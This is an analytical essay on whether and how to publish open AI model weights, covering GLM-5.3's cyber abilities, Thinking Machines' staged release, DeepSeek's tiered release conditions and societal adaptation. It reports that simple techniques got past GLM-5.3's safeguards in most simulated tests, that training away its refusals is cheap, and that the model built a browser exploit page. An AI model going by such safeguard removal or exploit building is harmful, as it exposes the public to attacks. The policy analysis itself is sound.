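If the 410 attempts were independent, a gap of six could easily be due to chance, so the two models may be equally good at the first task. The earlier models GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the second task, which is consistent with CAISI's finding that their cyber skills were similar. An Anthropic researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model combined several previously unknown flaws into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

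The evidence on safeguards is harder to interpret. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. However, Vonk estimates that training GLM-5.3 to stop refusing costs about $1,200. Better refusals would have stopped casual users but would have done little to stop a serious criminal. Anthropic's complaint about weak safeguards is therefore partly a complaint about publishing the weights at all.

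Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued a few weeks after the release that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 was about as capable, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP, then came to light in what some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might not be the right word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs.

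Black October is weak evidence against open weights, because it consisted mainly of disclosed flaws, which defenders can then fix. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

Anthropic has good evidence that attackers gained a dangerous ability. Lambert has some evidence that no disaster followed in the first two months, although skilled attackers avoid publicity and may need longer to prepare. Both can be right, because we can't infer how many people will attack from a higher chance of success per attack.

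### Release in steps while defences improve

Z.ai's delay was a staged release. The company gave a select group of partners access first and planned to admit more later. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary limits with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable models for security work.

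The American company Thinking Machines made a fuller case for steps in July 2026, after publishing the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The argument for this approach is:

1. Some effects become visible only when outsiders use a component.
2. With limited access, the developer can observe some of those effects and still change its plans.
3. Defenders can use the time between steps to reduce the harm from wider access.
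4. The developer will widen access when the evidence supports it and stop when it doesn't.

Therefore, a developer should release in steps while others prepare defences.

Early users can be a misleading sample, because vetted partners behave better than the public and people building weapons don't apply for early access. A developer can partly correct for this by also testing a copy it has deliberately made worse.

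The developer also can't see everything through a hosted service, as CLIP illustrates. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) suggests hosted fine-tuning as one step, which would let outsiders alter a model on the developer's servers. That might reveal more unexpected uses, but not those that require the raw weights.

A security company can try a model in eleven days, but thousands of hospitals can't update their computers in that time. Thinking Machines also acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that expanding access each time lets in more people who could misuse them. Starting with people who maintain widely used software helps, because one of their fixes can protect millions of users.

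A company's claim that it will stop a release is the hardest to believe, because once it has announced a date, customers expect the model and rivals may publish first. 刘 doubts that companies will keep self-written safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. A company can make its promise more credible by publishing its conditions before it knows the test results and letting outsiders check them.

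### What Thinking Machines and DeepSeek require

Thinking Machines wants a developer to assess whether a model is safe and whether the ecosystem around it is ready. To judge the model, the developer tests which harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. A ready ecosystem has several layers of defence, such as organisations that can fix flaws early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers who build better defensive tools. At each step, the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports.

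Before publishing Inkling, the company ran its own tests, including harmful requests and harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested the model:

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous weapons and cyberattacks |
| Apollo Research | Scheming and sabotage |

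The company also fine-tuned the model to find out the worst it could do. The company concluded that publishing the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

This assessment was thorough but mostly covered the model. Inkling was behind the frontier, so the company mainly asked whether it would add to the risk from models already available. The question about the ecosystem matters more for a model ahead of the others, and it is much harder to answer because organisations improve their defences at very different speeds.

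DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, published its conditions on 3 December 2026. It assesses four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that the company classifies a model separately for each risk, so a high overall benchmark score doesn't decide the matter. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, sets out the three tiers:

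| Tier | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish after its ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek compares the danger with its red lines, applies strict safeguards, considers a staged release and gets its ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | DeepSeek may publish only if it documents a safety margin below its red lines |

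For every model it plans to publish, DeepSeek also runs tests without the protections of its hosted service, because those protections don't come with the weights. At L2, it prioritizes safeguards that keep working after publication.

The policy in effect combines all three rules. DeepSeek presumes that it can publish L1 models and can't publish L3 models, and it leans towards releasing L2 models in stages. This is more practical than applying one rule to everything, but the L1 threshold moves. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 raised the baseline for cyber skills, so DeepSeek could afterwards classify a fairly dangerous model as L1. DeepSeek records each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which could reveal a gradual rise in risk but doesn't limit it.

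The ethics committee has at least seven members, all from DeepSeek's own teams, though it can invite outside experts. 程 also questions how anyone will quantify the safety margin. If the company doesn't say in advance how large a margin it needs, the committee can approve almost any L3 model for release.

### Preparing society for the harm

Some researchers put less weight on the decision to release. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), argue that controlling which AI systems spread gets harder as more developers can build them, and that it also blocks good uses. They recommend that society also adapt, which they define as reducing the harm expected from AI abilities that are already widespread. They divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage.

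These correspond roughly to the three factors in N × p × D, the expected harm when N people try, a share p succeed and each success does damage D. In email fraud, for example, prosecuting more fraudsters would discourage some from trying and so lower N. A bank can lower p by delaying unusual transfers for a day. It can also refund victims, which lowers D for them, though somebody still pays. These measures work whichever model wrote the email.

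Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that restrictions meant to keep AI away from bad actors are nearly impossible to enforce, concentrate power, and leave society fragile if a restricted model leaks. They also note that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. Mail providers and banks can see more of that context, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences there. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe likewise wants the security debate to move beyond denying attackers access to the best models.

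This argument is convincing about fraud and fairly convincing about software, but less so where defences are slow or very expensive. A company can send out a software fix overnight, while a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop and distribute. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through society over decades, which would leave time to adapt. If abilities spread within weeks, as GLM-5.3's did, defenders may fall behind. Lambert cites a report that cyberattack responders were strained in October, and interprets the strain as a sign that the system is working.

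A developer gains customers or prestige from publishing a model, while a hospital has to pay for the extra security. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controlling AI systems. This seems right, because withholding a model for six months gives the hospital time to prepare, and that preparation eventually makes the model safer to publish.

### One decision under all three rules

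In this invented example, a small firm has trained a model that tracks any object the user selects in a video. The model has 3 million weights and processes 30 frames a second on a $60 board, without a graphics processor or a network connection. The firm built it for filming football matches and keeping track of cattle, and is considering publishing the weights.

A good tracker that runs on a $60 board could have good uses, such as helping a cart follow a warehouse worker. It could also make weapon builders less dependent on Jetson computers, which cost $249 or more and were used in the Russian drones described earlier.

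The firm therefore trains a copy on vehicles, as a weapon builder might, and compares it with the best free tracker:

| Tracker | Board | Vehicles followed to the end, out of 100 videos |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's model | $60 board | 80 |
| Best free tracker | $60 board | 76 |
| Best free tracker | Jetson | 88 |

A supporter of openness would publish now. Four videos could be due to chance, and a weapon builder can already get almost the same result on the same board. The answer would change if the free tracker had followed only 30 vehicles on the $60 board, because publishing would then give weapon builders a cheap alternative to the Jetson.

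Someone who applies the cautious rule strictly would withhold the model, because it can follow a lorry as easily as a cow and no further test will change that. The firm couldn't offer hosted access as a compromise, because a new picture arrives every 33 milliseconds and sending it to a server and back over a mobile network often takes longer. But someone who applies the rule only to catastrophic harm, as Anthropic more or less does, would probably let the firm publish. That answer would change if there were good evidence that the model would let a small group launch thousands of drones at once.

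A supporter of staged release would first lend cameras with the model locked inside to perhaps 50 testers, and consult specialists in drone warfare and domestic abuse. The testers would find faults and new beneficial uses, but probably wouldn't discover how to use the model in a weapon. The firm also couldn't do much to prepare defences during the trial, because jamming a drone's radio link doesn't stop a drone that steers itself, and a small firm can't build shelters. A short trial is therefore enough, unless an organisation that protects civilians asks for time to test its equipment against the tracker.

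| Rule | Answer | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless someone shows a serious harm | Publish now | Free trackers work badly on cheap boards |
| Withhold until the developer shows safety | Don't publish | Nothing the firm could realistically show |
| The same, for catastrophic harms only | Publish | A small group could launch thousands of drones with it |
| Release in steps | Publish after a short trial | A defender needs more time |

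Under any of these rules, the firm should run the vehicle test before publishing and withhold the copy it trained on vehicles. DeepSeek's policy would be of little help, because its four risks don't include drones that track people or vehicles. Thinking Machines' question about accessibility is more useful, because the firm's main contribution is to make an existing ability cheaper.

The disagreement would be sharper if the free tracker had followed 60 vehicles on the cheap board. A supporter of openness would ask whether weapon builders would give up a Jetson that follows 88 vehicles for the firm's model, which follows 80. They might if Jetsons became scarce, but the firm cannot find out whether they would. Given that doubt, the supporter of openness would publish, the strict supporter of caution would not, and the supporter of steps would keep the model inside locked cameras for longer.
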